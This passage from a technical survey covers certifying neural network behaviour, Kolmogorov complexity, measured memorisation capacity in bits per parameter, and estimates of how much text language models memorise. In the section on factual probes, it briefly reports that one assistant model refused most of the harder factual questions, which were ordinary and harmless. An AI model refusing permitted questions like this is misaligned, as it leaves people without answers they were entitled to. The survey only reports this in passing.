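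The relaxed checker accepts some false claims. For example, a circuit might leave its first n bits alone and scramble the other 2n without visible structure. Only 2^n inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, and each has about a 2^(−n) chance of producing an output that does too, so the circuit has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. The checker must accept all such circuits that have P, and ARC expects it to accept others with the same structure that lack P. The 99% condition allows these errors because such circuits are a tiny share of all random circuits. A user who wants to certify a particular network, perhaps from somebody they don't trust, therefore has no guarantee that it isn't one of these exceptions.

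### Truths without a reason

One objection to the conjecture is that many mathematical truths have no reason shorter than the computation that confirms them. If an arbitrary program runs for exactly 15,000 steps, there may be no shorter explanation than the run itself. Gödel's speed-up theorem likewise shows that some short statements have only enormously long proofs in a given system. The hash network is similar, since the token never appears only because no beginning happens to produce the chosen value.

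These examples don't refute ARC's conjecture, because none of them is a surprising coincidence. The hash network's claim was more than 99.9999999% likely to be true, and a program has to either stop at some step or run forever. ARC chose property P to be so unlikely that we wouldn't expect even one circuit to have it by chance.

Another form of the objection is that circuits might have property P for endlessly many kinds of reasons, which no single fast checker could recognise. A circuit might also have P for no reason, however unlikely that is. ARC thinks that nobody can rule this out, and that if the conjecture is true, it is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics. ARC still expects that people could find a checker that works. As of December 2026, nobody has published a proof or refutation, and the support for the conjecture remains mostly intuition. ARC has written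 that a refutation might make it give up its belief that neural networks are explainable in its sense.

### Short proofs for Max-of-K

Some trained networks have short proofs of fairly strong claims about them. Gross and colleagues tested their proofs on 151 Max-of-4 transformers, each trained from a different random starting point. On average, these transformers are right on 99.92% of sequences.

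Each network has a single attention layer, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. The weight on a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, so in the sequence 12, 30, 57, 41 nearly all of it falls on 57. The network then copies the number it attends to. Copying fails only for numbers up to about 6, which are the largest in only about 0.01% of sequences. Two other parts of the network, one that depends on the order of the numbers and one that passes the last number directly to the output, contribute almost nothing.

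The first proof to use this structure groups sequences by their largest number, their last number, and one other. Because attention takes an average, Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on all the simplified sequences that contain only those numbers, it is also right on mixtures of them. The number of simplified sequences grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, 64, so they call this the cubic proof. Sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every triple. For example, they group all sufficiently small third numbers and assume the worst case. If the network still gives the right answer, it is right for every number in the group. If not, the proof counts the whole group as wrong.

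| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive check | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks. The last column gives the number of free parameters a description of the network's behaviour would still need if the structure assumed in the proof were exactly right.

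The figure of 2^47 operations for the exhaustive check seems high. Each network uses about 8,300 weights at up to four positions, so checking every sequence should take roughly 2^16 operations per sequence and 2^40 in total. Even so, the cubic proof takes over 30,000 times fewer operations. Running the network for the cubic proof's 2^25 operations would test only about 500 of the 16.8 million sequences, which could guarantee an accuracy of 0.003%.

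The averaging trick shows how much a small piece of understanding can strengthen a proof. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on the same number y. When y = 1 the parts are 10 and −10, and when y = 2 they are both 0, so the sum is always 0. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives 0 and −10, which guarantees only that the sum is at least −10. Moving the second part's average for each y into the first part beforehand gives the correct value of 0. In the sub-cubic proof, this step doubles the guaranteed accuracy and adds almost no computation.

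These certificates are short as well as quick to check, because one mathematical argument covers every network of this design. The truth table for Max-of-20 has 64^16 times as many entries as the one for Max-of-4, but checking the cubic proof takes only about 25 times as much computation, because that computation grows with the square of K.

### Leftover noise in the weights

The proofs that need less computation give weaker guarantees because the explanation is only approximately true. The values that determine attention form a 64-by-64 table, the product of several smaller matrices. One simple pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", accounts for almost all of the table, and the rest looks like noise. The main pattern's singular value, which measures its strength, is about 7,800, while the next largest is about 13.

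A checker can confirm that the noise is small by multiplying out the matrices. To avoid that work, it has to bound the noise in the product from the noise in each factor, without information about how the separate errors combine. If 32 errors of equal size have random signs, their sum is typically about 5.7 times the size of one error. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and their sum is 32 times the size of one error. Over three successive multiplications, the gap between the typical and the worst case grows to a factor of about 180. A sound proof must allow for the worst case unless it can rule that case out. When Gross and colleagues approximated each factor separately, the bound on the noise was orders of magnitude larger than the real noise, and the guaranteed accuracy was trivial.

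They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to add up. Random functions are similar, but the counting argument doesn't prove this suspicion. The checker can already read the noise in the weights, so a certificate would only have to show that the noise does little harm. The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to check this, and nobody has proved that it must be large.

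The comparison between networks supports the idea that noise weakens the bounds. In networks where the main attention pattern was stronger relative to the next one, proofs of the same length gave higher guarantees. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, this ratio accounted for about 41% of the variation. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones that assume typical noise, though these would no longer be sound certificates. ARC, which funded the project, has the same aim.

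### Larger networks

Researchers have since extended the method to other small tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues on networks trained to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two rotations, into one. In Wu's work, a more detailed explanation of the network gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

The same paper tries to automate the proofs, which people had written by hand for each task. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that breaks down the activity in all layers into a shared set of features. The proof replaces each layer's activity with the crosscoder's reconstruction and bounds the error one layer at a time. Each layer can multiply the error from the previous one by up to its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If four layers each have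 a constant of 3, an error of 0.01 can grow to 0.81, before counting any new errors.

The main experiments used a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The method gave a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer, but the errors for the whole model were too large to guarantee anything. Much of the error comes from features that act on the same unit at once. A penalty during the crosscoder's training reduced this overlap, though the bound for the whole model remained vacuous. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without it.

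Work with conventional verifiers has reached a similar stage. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied individual layers of GPT-2 and other small language models. They proved bounds on how far a layer's output can differ from that of a simpler, more interpretable substitute when synonyms replace words in a sentence. Their verifier could not track all the altered sentences through the whole model, so they used examples to build a separate set of possible activations at each layer. As a result, the layer bounds do not combine into a guarantee about the model's final output.

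## Measuring how many random bits a network can hold

A network that has memorised random data must contain about as many bits as the data. To measure how much a network can hold, experimenters need data that have no short description. No test can confirm that a given file lacks one, so they generate random data themselves.

### Why nobody can test for incompressibility

A compression program such as zip can only show that a file has a short description. If it shrinks a file from ten million bits to seven million, the file's Kolmogorov complexity is at most seven million bits plus the length of the decompression program. If it fails to shrink the file, a short description may still exist. A general-purpose compressor finds no pattern in the digits of π, for example, even though a short program can generate them. DeMoss and colleagues compressed the weights of their networks, so they too obtained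 only upper bounds on complexity, which a better compressor might have lowered.

*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) describes a procedure that eventually finds the best upper bound on a string's complexity. It runs all programs for longer and longer and keeps track of the shortest one that has printed the string so far. The length of this program never increases, and it eventually equals the string's complexity. But nobody can tell when this has happened, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print the string.

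Mathematical proof doesn't help either. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1971 that for every consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, there is a constant L such that the theory cannot prove "C(x) > L" for any string x. Kritchman and Raz (2010), in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, relate his proof to Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words" defines that integer in ten words.

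The proof adapts the earlier argument that no program computes C(x). If a theory proves only true statements, we can write a program that searches its theorems for one of the form "C(x) > k" and prints x when it finds one. The program only has to contain the theory's axioms and rules and the number k, so for large k it is shorter than k bits. It therefore cannot print a string of complexity above k, which means the theory has no such theorem.

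The argument also works if we assume only that the theory is consistent. Suppose the theory proved "C(x) > k" and this were false. Then some program of at most k bits would print x, and the steps of its run could be written out as a proof of this in the theory, contradicting the theorem "C(x) > k".

Bédard illustrates this with ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. If the shortest program that lists ZFC's theorems had 5,000 bits, nearly all strings of 6,000 bits would have a complexity above 5,000, but ZFC could not prove this for any of them. Shen estimates that the constant is below about 100,000 for most natural choices of theory and programming language. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity far above 100,000, but ZFC cannot prove it.

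But someone who tossed the coin doesn't need a proof. Fewer than one in 2^100,000 strings of a million bits have a complexity below 900,000, so the chance of having tossed one is negligible. This reasoning depends on how the string was produced, not on any property of the string. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) make a similar point about datasets in *Physics of Language Models*. A fixed dataset requires no minimum number of weights, because somebody could build the data into the network's architecture. A lower bound is possible only for data drawn at random after the architecture is fixed.

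On a computer, the random bits usually come from a pseudorandom generator rather than a coin, so the data do have a short description. But if the generator is secure, ordinary training will not find that description, for the reason given earlier.

### Planting random data

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues turned this idea into a way to measure a language model's capacity in *How much can language models memorize?* (2026, first circulated in 2025). Tan, Du and Feng followed the same method in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), using sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. With these numbers, the method works as follows.

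1. Draw every token independently, with equal probability for each of the 2,048 possibilities. A token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits.
2. Train a network to predict each token from the ones before it, until its predictions have almost stopped improving.
3. For each sequence, add up −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct token. The sum is the sequence's code length, the number of bits it takes to write down the sequence with the help of the network's predictions.
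4. Subtract the code length from 704 to get the number of bits memorised about that sequence, and add up the results for all the sequences.
5. Train again on larger datasets until this total stops rising. The level at which it stops is the network's capacity.
6. Repeat the measurement for networks of other sizes, and fit a line to capacity against the number of parameters.

For example, if a network gives every correct token a probability of 1/2, the code length is 64 bits and the network has memorised 640 bits. Because the sequences are random, one carries no information about another, so a network can shorten a sequence's code only by storing the sequence in its weights. On ordinary text, a low code length could also come from learning the language. As a check, Tan and colleagues scored 1,024 random sequences that the networks had not been trained on, and found less than 0.25 memorised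 bits per sequence.

One of their experiments shows the plateau. They trained a network with 197,000 weights on datasets of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 sequences. The datasets contained 1.4, 2.9 and 5.8 million bits, but the weights stored only about 620,000, 620,000 and 653,000, so the average stored per sequence fell from 303 bits to 151 and then to 80.

Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, and estimated that GPT-style models hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold 3.6 billion random bits, or 450 megabytes.

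### Numerical precision

The number of bits in the weights sets a theoretical limit on capacity, but trained networks stay far below it. Morris and colleagues found that going from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised measured capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested how much precision the weights need by rounding them after training. With 16-bit weights, their networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. Rounding to 8 bits made almost no difference, but rounding to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. The stored information doesn't depend on the last digits of the weights, and at 8 bits the networks use about a quarter of the available space.

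### Ordinary text

For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues separate unintended memorisation, which is information about the particular dataset, from generalisation, which is information about the process that produces such data. When they trained models on larger and larger datasets, the models memorised until they reached capacity. With still more data, unintended memorisation fell and the models began to generalise.

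Once the network is full, training it on more random sequences doesn't increase the total number of bits it stores, so each sequence gets a smaller share. Text contains patterns that occur in many samples, and learning one shortens the code for all of them. A full network can therefore reduce its loss more by learning such a pattern than by storing the details of one sample. The next section covers how much of their capacity real models use for details.

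### Other measurements

Other experiments with random data have given results between 0.5 and 4 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person's gender, date and place of birth, university, subject and employer are random and together carry 47.6 bits, and the name adds a few more. The biographies also contain ordinary English phrases, so the calculation uses only the loss on words that state a fact.

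Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used 100,000 random strings of 100 bits, some of which appeared in training far more often than others. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* uses random labels for random four-token inputs. Basareh and colleagues used the random facts described earlier. Tan and colleagues mainly studied LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model.

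| Measurement | Data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, all weights trained | Random tokens | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters on a small model | Random tokens | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures per fact | Invented biographies | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| Basareh and colleagues, larger datasets | Random facts | 2.0 to 2.2 |
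| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures per fact | Invented biographies | about 1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary strings | 0.5 to 1 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.785 |

Every figure in the table is the amount that some training procedure stored, and a better procedure might store more. Tan and colleagues call their measurements lower bounds, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* makes the same reservation. The only guaranteed upper limit on what a network has memorised is still the total number of bits in its weights.

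### Length of training

Networks need long training to store as much as they can. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, capacity doubled from about 1 to 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training instead of 100. Tan and colleagues measured capacity at several points between 16,000 and 256,000 training steps, and the early measurements were 14 to 34% below the final ones. At the end, capacity was still growing by 2 to 7% with each doubling of training time.

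*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* reports that a network needs roughly 12 · e^(11.1f) passes through a dataset to learn it, where f is the dataset's size as a fraction of the network's estimated capacity. A dataset that fills a quarter of the capacity takes about 190 passes, and one that fills half takes about 3,100. The experiments did not test datasets that fill much more than half the capacity.

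Short exposure probably explains much of the low figure that Nguyen and colleagues report. They showed the string of rank k with probability proportional to 1/k, so in their longer runs the network was trained on the most common string about four million times and on the rarest only about 40 times.

They also found that networks memorise faster with practice. When all the strings were replaced halfway through training, the networks learned the new set faster than the first. The largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, learned some new strings after a single presentation. The number of exposures needed therefore depends partly on the network's earlier training, and a measurement from a short run reflects both how fast the network memorises and how much it can hold.

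Other training data use the same weights, so they can reduce a network's capacity for useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies with "junk" text in a ratio of one to seven. With 100 exposures per fact, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When they marked the useful text with a special token at the start, as a web address might mark an encyclopedia article, it fell by only a factor of 2. With 1,000 exposures per fact and no marker, it fell by a factor of 1.3.

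### Training settings

The networks behind the 0.785 figure were tiny, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and the training settings made memorisation harder. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, was 20%. Strong weight decay pulled the weights towards zero, and training stopped after 100 passes without a clear improvement. These settings suit the paper's comparison of memorisation with learning arithmetic under the same conditions, but they make the result a poor guide to how much such networks could store.

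Basareh and colleagues measured how hyperparameter tuning affects the number of weights a network needs to store facts. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had done, the number of weights needed outside the embedding table grew roughly as the 1.5th power of the number of facts. When they also tuned several other hyperparameters, including weight decay, the number of weights needed grew much more slowly than the number of facts. They attribute the linear laws in earlier work to short training and limited tuning.

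Their own results still approach a linear law if you count every weight, including the embedding table. The number of bits per parameter rises from 0.72 for the smallest dataset to just over 2, then levels off.

Tuning also affected whether the networks could use a pattern in the data. Some datasets contained only symmetric relations, such as "is a sibling of", where half of the facts imply the other half. Well-tuned networks needed less width to learn these facts than to learn unrelated ones. With limited tuning, the networks needed the same width for both.

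### Ways of counting

Morris and colleagues count partly memorised sequences, while Basareh and colleagues require the network's top answer to be right for every fact. The stricter standard gives a lower figure because a network can get every fact right only when it stores less than its maximum. Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks learned nearly all the facts when the data carried at most 1.8 bits per parameter, although the most they stored was 2 to 2.3 bits per parameter.

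Nguyen and colleagues count a string as 100 memorised bits once the network predicts 90% of its bits correctly. By the earlier formula for certificates with errors, a description that gets 10% of a random string's bits wrong needs to be only 53% as long as the string. A string that just passes the threshold may therefore represent only about 53 stored bits, so this part of the method overstates the capacity. But strings below the threshold count as zero even if the network has stored part of them.

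These differences do not fully explain why networks store about 2 bits per parameter when trained on facts and about 3.6 when trained on random tokens. Short training cannot be the whole reason, because Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact and still measured no more than 2.2. The networks also differ in size and design, and the studies don't show which difference matters.

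### Position of the weights

Tan and colleagues found that capacity also depends on where the trained weights are. A LoRA adapter changes a large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, and the width of the thin matrices is its rank. On a frozen model with 2.2 million parameters, adapters of rank 1 stored 2.39 bits per parameter and adapters of rank 16 stored 3.40. Of three adapters with about 37,000 weights each, the one attached to the attention layers stored 2.03 bits per parameter, and the one attached to the MLP layers, which process each position separately, stored 3.06.

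In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, by contrast, networks with no MLP layers stored about as much per parameter as ordinary ones after 1,000 exposures, but less than two thirds as much after 100. Attention layers can therefore store facts, but they seem to take longer.

The frozen part of a model can also stop an adapter from using what it has stored. Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to a model with random weights and measured only 0.71 bits per parameter. The scale of the frozen output layer was so small that no token could get a probability above about 2%. Even if the adapter had stored every token perfectly, the model could have saved only about half of the 11 bits per token. When they added one trainable number that multiplied all the output scores, the measurement rose to 3.23 bits per parameter, higher than for an adapter on a pretrained model.

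On larger pretrained models from the Qwen2.5 family, rank-1 adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and these values were still rising when training ended. The models started at a disadvantage because they had been pretrained on real text. The smaller one initially gave random sequences a code length of 1,068 bits, so the adapter had to cut 364 bits before the method counted anything as memorised.

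Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixture-of-experts networks. Those with 32 experts used 8.8% of their weights at a time but had only 1.3 times less capacity than ordinary networks of the same total size.

### Finding the size at which storage fails

Suppose a network has 10 million parameters and stores 3.6 bits in each, for a total capacity of 36 million bits. We train it on the full truth table of a random yes/no function of n bits, which contains N = 2^n random bits. A network that knows nothing gives each answer a probability of 1/2, so its average loss is 1 bit per entry. If it can store C bits and uses them efficiently, the average loss falls to

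1 − C/N

when N is larger than C, and to zero when the whole table fits.

| Input bits | Table size in bits | Share stored | Average loss per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16.8 million | 100% | 0 |
| 25 | 33.6 million | 100% | 0 |
| 26 | 67.1 million | 54% | 0.46 |
| 27 | 134 million | 27% | 0.73 |
| 28 | 268 million | 13% | 0.87 |
| 30 | 1,074 million | 3% | 0.97 |

The table therefore fits in the network at 25 input bits but not at 26. In practice, the loss at 25 bits would probably stay slightly above zero, because the table would fill 93% of the capacity and the last part takes longest to learn. Training software usually reports loss in natural logarithms, where a pure guess gives a loss of 0.693 instead of 1 and the loss at 26 bits would be about 0.32.

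The estimate depends only weakly on the capacity figure, because each additional input bit doubles the table. With 0.785 bits per parameter instead of 3.6, the largest table that fits has 22 input bits instead of 25. If the weights have 16 bits each, the network contains 160 million bits, so by the counting argument it cannot store most random tables with 28 input bits, however well it is trained.

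The loss measures how much the network has stored but not how its errors are distributed. At 26 input bits, the network might store 54% of the entries exactly and give each possible answer a 50% probability on the rest, so about 23% of its answers would be wrong. Or it might be right on about 90% of the entries, with 90% confidence in every answer. Both networks have an average loss of about 0.46 bits. They correspond to the two kinds of certificate described earlier, one that lists part of a table and leaves the rest to guessing, and one that uses a covering code.

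The loss can also level off above zero because training was too short or went badly. To tell whether capacity is the cause, one can multiply the saving per entry by the number of entries. If it is, the product is about the same for tables of 26 and 27 input bits, and further training hardly raises it.

Severe overloading can make the measured storage misleadingly low. An adapter on the smaller Qwen2.5 model stored 54% of the bits in 3,200 random sequences, but when Tan and colleagues gave it 6,400, the measured storage was zero. The loss on a table far above capacity may therefore be higher than the formula predicts.

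The remaining loss also gives the length of the corrections needed to recover the table from the network. At 26 input bits, the loss is 0.46 bits for each of 67.1 million entries, or about 31 million bits in total. The corrections and the 36 million bits stored in the network add up to the full length of the table.

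## Estimating how much of a trained model is memorised

A network trained on random data can only memorise it. A language model learns from text that mixes grammar, arithmetic and widely repeated facts with details that occur only once, and its total capacity doesn't show how much is used for each. Morris and colleagues measured 3.6 bits of memorised data per parameter in models trained on random tokens. At that rate, memorised data would take up 22.5% of a 16-bit weight.

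That figure is a rough ceiling for real models, though better training might store more. It depends on the number format, since the same stored bits take up a larger share of an 8-bit weight. DeMoss and colleagues point out that much of the information in a network's weights is noise left over from the random starting values and from training, so the remaining 77.5% can't be counted as general skills.

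The ceiling also limits how much text a model can store word for word. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 25 billion random bits. Suppose it trains on a trillion tokens, and each token still carries 2.5 bits of uncertainty after the model has used every pattern it has learned. Storing text exactly then takes 2.5 bits per token, so the model has room for about 1% of its training data.

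It is harder to tell how much of this capacity real models use. Researchers have looked for facts that can't be derived from a rule, passages that a model can continue word for word, weights that matter for only a few examples, and short descriptions of whole networks.

### Arbitrary facts

The year a museum opened doesn't follow from anything else, so a model that reliably gives the right year must have stored it. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) used 1,400 questions about facts of this kind to estimate the size of models whose makers don't publish it. Li has revised the paper since it first appeared in April 2026.

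The largest group of questions, 557, comes from the database Wikidata, and many of them ask for founding years. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that person. Li used six models of different sizes to sort the questions into seven difficulty tiers. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest model that answers it, and the hardest tier holds the questions that none of the six could answer.

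Li then tested 93 models with published weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and a straight-line fit of accuracy against the logarithm of size accounted for 91% of the variation. The same fit can be used to estimate a closed model's size from its score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

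The estimates of trillions of parameters depend entirely on the assumption that closed models follow the same line as open ones, not on a counting bound. A founding year with 500 plausible values carries about 9 bits, so 1,400 such facts contain only 12,600 bits, which 3,500 parameters could hold at 3.6 bits per parameter.

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reproduced the first version and found that its estimates were fragile. That version subtracted points for wrong answers but, contrary to its own text, set negative tier scores to zero. This favoured small models, which guess more often. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, for example because several researchers shared a name. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied with alternative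 scoring choices that gave estimates between 1.9 and 10.4 trillion, and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version drops the penalty and removes 89 questions.

Newer models answer hardly more of these questions than older models of the same size, and this result held up much better. Li measured a gain of 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis of factual recall in several ways and found the same. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights also predicted recall better than the number active on each token. Both findings fit the idea that arbitrary facts take up space in the weights, and that better training methods do little to reduce that space.

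An answer that looks arbitrary may still be partly derivable. If a model can use a region's history to narrow a university's founding date to a 16-year range, it needs to store only 4 bits instead of 9. Letting models reason before they answered raised scores by 2.3 points on average and by 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Li attributes this to better retrieval of stored facts, but the scores alone cannot rule out that some models worked out part of the answer.

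Refusals have the opposite effect and make the estimate too low, because the scoring counts a refusal as not knowing the answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it refused to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while the older model refused 15%.

Even a perfect score would not show how many facts a model has stored. Each tier has 200 questions regardless of how many facts of that difficulty exist, so a model that answers 80% of a tier's questions has not necessarily stored 80% of the facts at that difficulty.

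### Text that models can reproduce

The usual test for memorised text is to give a model 50 tokens from its training data and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. A match can also occur because the continuation is easy to predict. For example, the training data may contain a list of the multiples of seven, but a model that can multiply will reproduce the list without having stored it.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and, for comparison, on 5,000 passages from entries dated after the data ended.

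| Length of continuation | Reproduced from training data | Rate expected from predictability alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For short continuations, about a quarter of the apparent memorisation is as likely with text the model has never seen. For long continuations, even the 0.04% is too high, because it comes from a single passage whose text was in the training data.

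Testing for exact reproduction misses passages that the model has partly stored, so Cooper and colleagues also calculated the probability that the model would produce each continuation. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability exceeded a level that only about 0.1% of unseen passages reach. After subtracting the expected false positives, they found that the model had memorised 2.64% of the 50-token continuations and 1.06% of the 10-token ones. The longer continuations are reproduced exactly less often, but they give clearer evidence of memorisation because unseen text almost never gets a high probability over 50 tokens. Both percentages are lower bounds, since a different prompt might reveal more memorised text.

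The amounts are much larger for some books. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books in its training data, comparing each with a later book by the same author. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was higher than that of any passage in the later book, excluding quotations of older text. The memorised passages covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games* and a little under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

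The thresholds for these books were as low as 10^(−27) to 10^(−21) for a passage of 50 tokens. A probability of 10^(−21) corresponds to an average of about 0.38 per token, and means that the passage can be encoded in about 70 bits using the model's predictions. That is strong evidence of memory, but anyone sampling from the model would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts to be reasonably sure of seeing the passage. With 100,000 attempts per passage, the expected share of *The Da Vinci Code* recovered exactly is only 12.3%. The memorised share of the book can therefore be 12% or 68%, depending on whether one means text that the model will produce or text that has left a trace in its weights.

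*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models. Most attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book, though a few recovered nearly all of one. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and results from a few selected books are weak evidence about the average document.

How often a passage occurs in the training data also affects any estimate of storage. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "recollected" sequences, which appear at most five times, from "recited" ones, which appear more often. A licence notice that appears in 10,000 documents has to be stored only once, so counting the documents that contain memorised text would count the same few hundred bits 10,000 times.

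*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) finds that the share of training sequences a model reproduces grows roughly with the logarithm of its size. But larger models are also better at rebuilding text from common patterns, so the rising reproduction rate overstates how much more they have stored. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) discounts continuations that are common in general, which removed up to 90% of the apparent cases of memorisation for four-token names. It finds that as models grow, a smaller share of what they reproduce is truly memorised.

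However, part of the growth is real. Nguyen and colleagues note that larger language models need fewer presentations to memorise a sentence, but they also predict language better, which makes the cause hard to identify. Their experiments used random strings, where predicting language doesn't help, and larger networks still memorised faster.

### Weights that serve few examples

Testing a model's outputs can't show which weights produce them. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the part of a network that memorises and see which abilities the network lost as a result.

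The method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised example, some directions have very high curvature, because a small change destroys the memory. But these directions differ from one memorised example to the next. Suppose 1,000 examples each have a curvature of 100 in a different direction. The average curvature in each of these directions, taken over all the examples, is only 0.1. A direction that matters for every example, with a curvature of 1 each time, has an average curvature of 1. Low average curvature therefore suggests that a direction matters for few examples, or none.

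Merullo and colleagues ran a model on about 20 million tokens and used the input activations and backpropagated gradients at each MLP weight matrix to estimate its average curvature. They then split each matrix into components, ranked them by curvature, and deleted the lowest-ranked ones.

An image classifier gave the clearest test, because the experimenters had given random labels to 10% of its training images and so knew exactly what it had memorised. The edit reduced the share of these labels that the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share of the same images for which it gave the true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently learned general rules that also applied to the mislabelled images, but the memorised labels had been overriding them.

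They then edited three layers of OLMo 2 7B, a language model, and compared its scores with those of the original.

| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

These numbers do not measure how much of each ability is memorised. Answering a factual question without a source always depends on stored information, yet most of these answers survived the edit. Common facts, such as a country's largest city, were hardly affected, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. The edit seems to separate weights that few inputs use from weights that many inputs use, and a frequently repeated fact is stored in the second group even though it is memorised.

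The drop in mathematical performance is just as ambiguous. In one problem about sheep, the edited model set out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It might have lost a memorised table of sums, or a precise general procedure that only arithmetic uses. Merullo and colleagues leave both explanations open. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so it removed more than the ability to recite memorised text.

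### Compressing trained networks

A compressed copy of a network is a description of the network's function, so the size of the copy limits how much the network can have memorised. If a network compresses to a million bits, it can't contain two million bits of random data. Ordinary compression programs compress networks poorly, however, because they preserve all the noise in the weights.

DeMoss and colleagues removed this noise by looking for simpler weights that changed the loss on the training data by less than a fixed amount. Their compressed files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler methods. The rise in complexity during memorisation and the later fall, described earlier, occurred during grokking, when a network suddenly starts to answer new examples correctly long after memorising its training examples. Without regularisation, which penalises complicated weights, the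 networks never generalised and their compressed size stayed high. The rise and fall appeared at every limit on the change in loss that they tried.

This is good evidence that a network can replace a memorised table with a rule, but only for small networks trained on arithmetic, where a short rule covers every example. The compressed size is also only an upper limit. The procedure preserves the loss only on the training data, so the simplified network may behave differently on other inputs.

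Compression has also produced guarantees for language models. DeMoss and colleagues describe work from 2024 by Lotfi and colleagues, who used a bound of the form

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n).

K is the network's Kolmogorov complexity, which can be replaced by the network's compressed size, n is the number of training examples, and the bound fails with probability at most δ. With 10 million examples and a network that compresses to a million bits, the last term is about 0.22. With 10 million bits it is about 0.71, which makes the bound of little use. Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first meaningful bounds for language models by restricting training so that the networks compressed very well. Their result doesn't show that ordinary language models compress as well.

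### Description length from the loss curve

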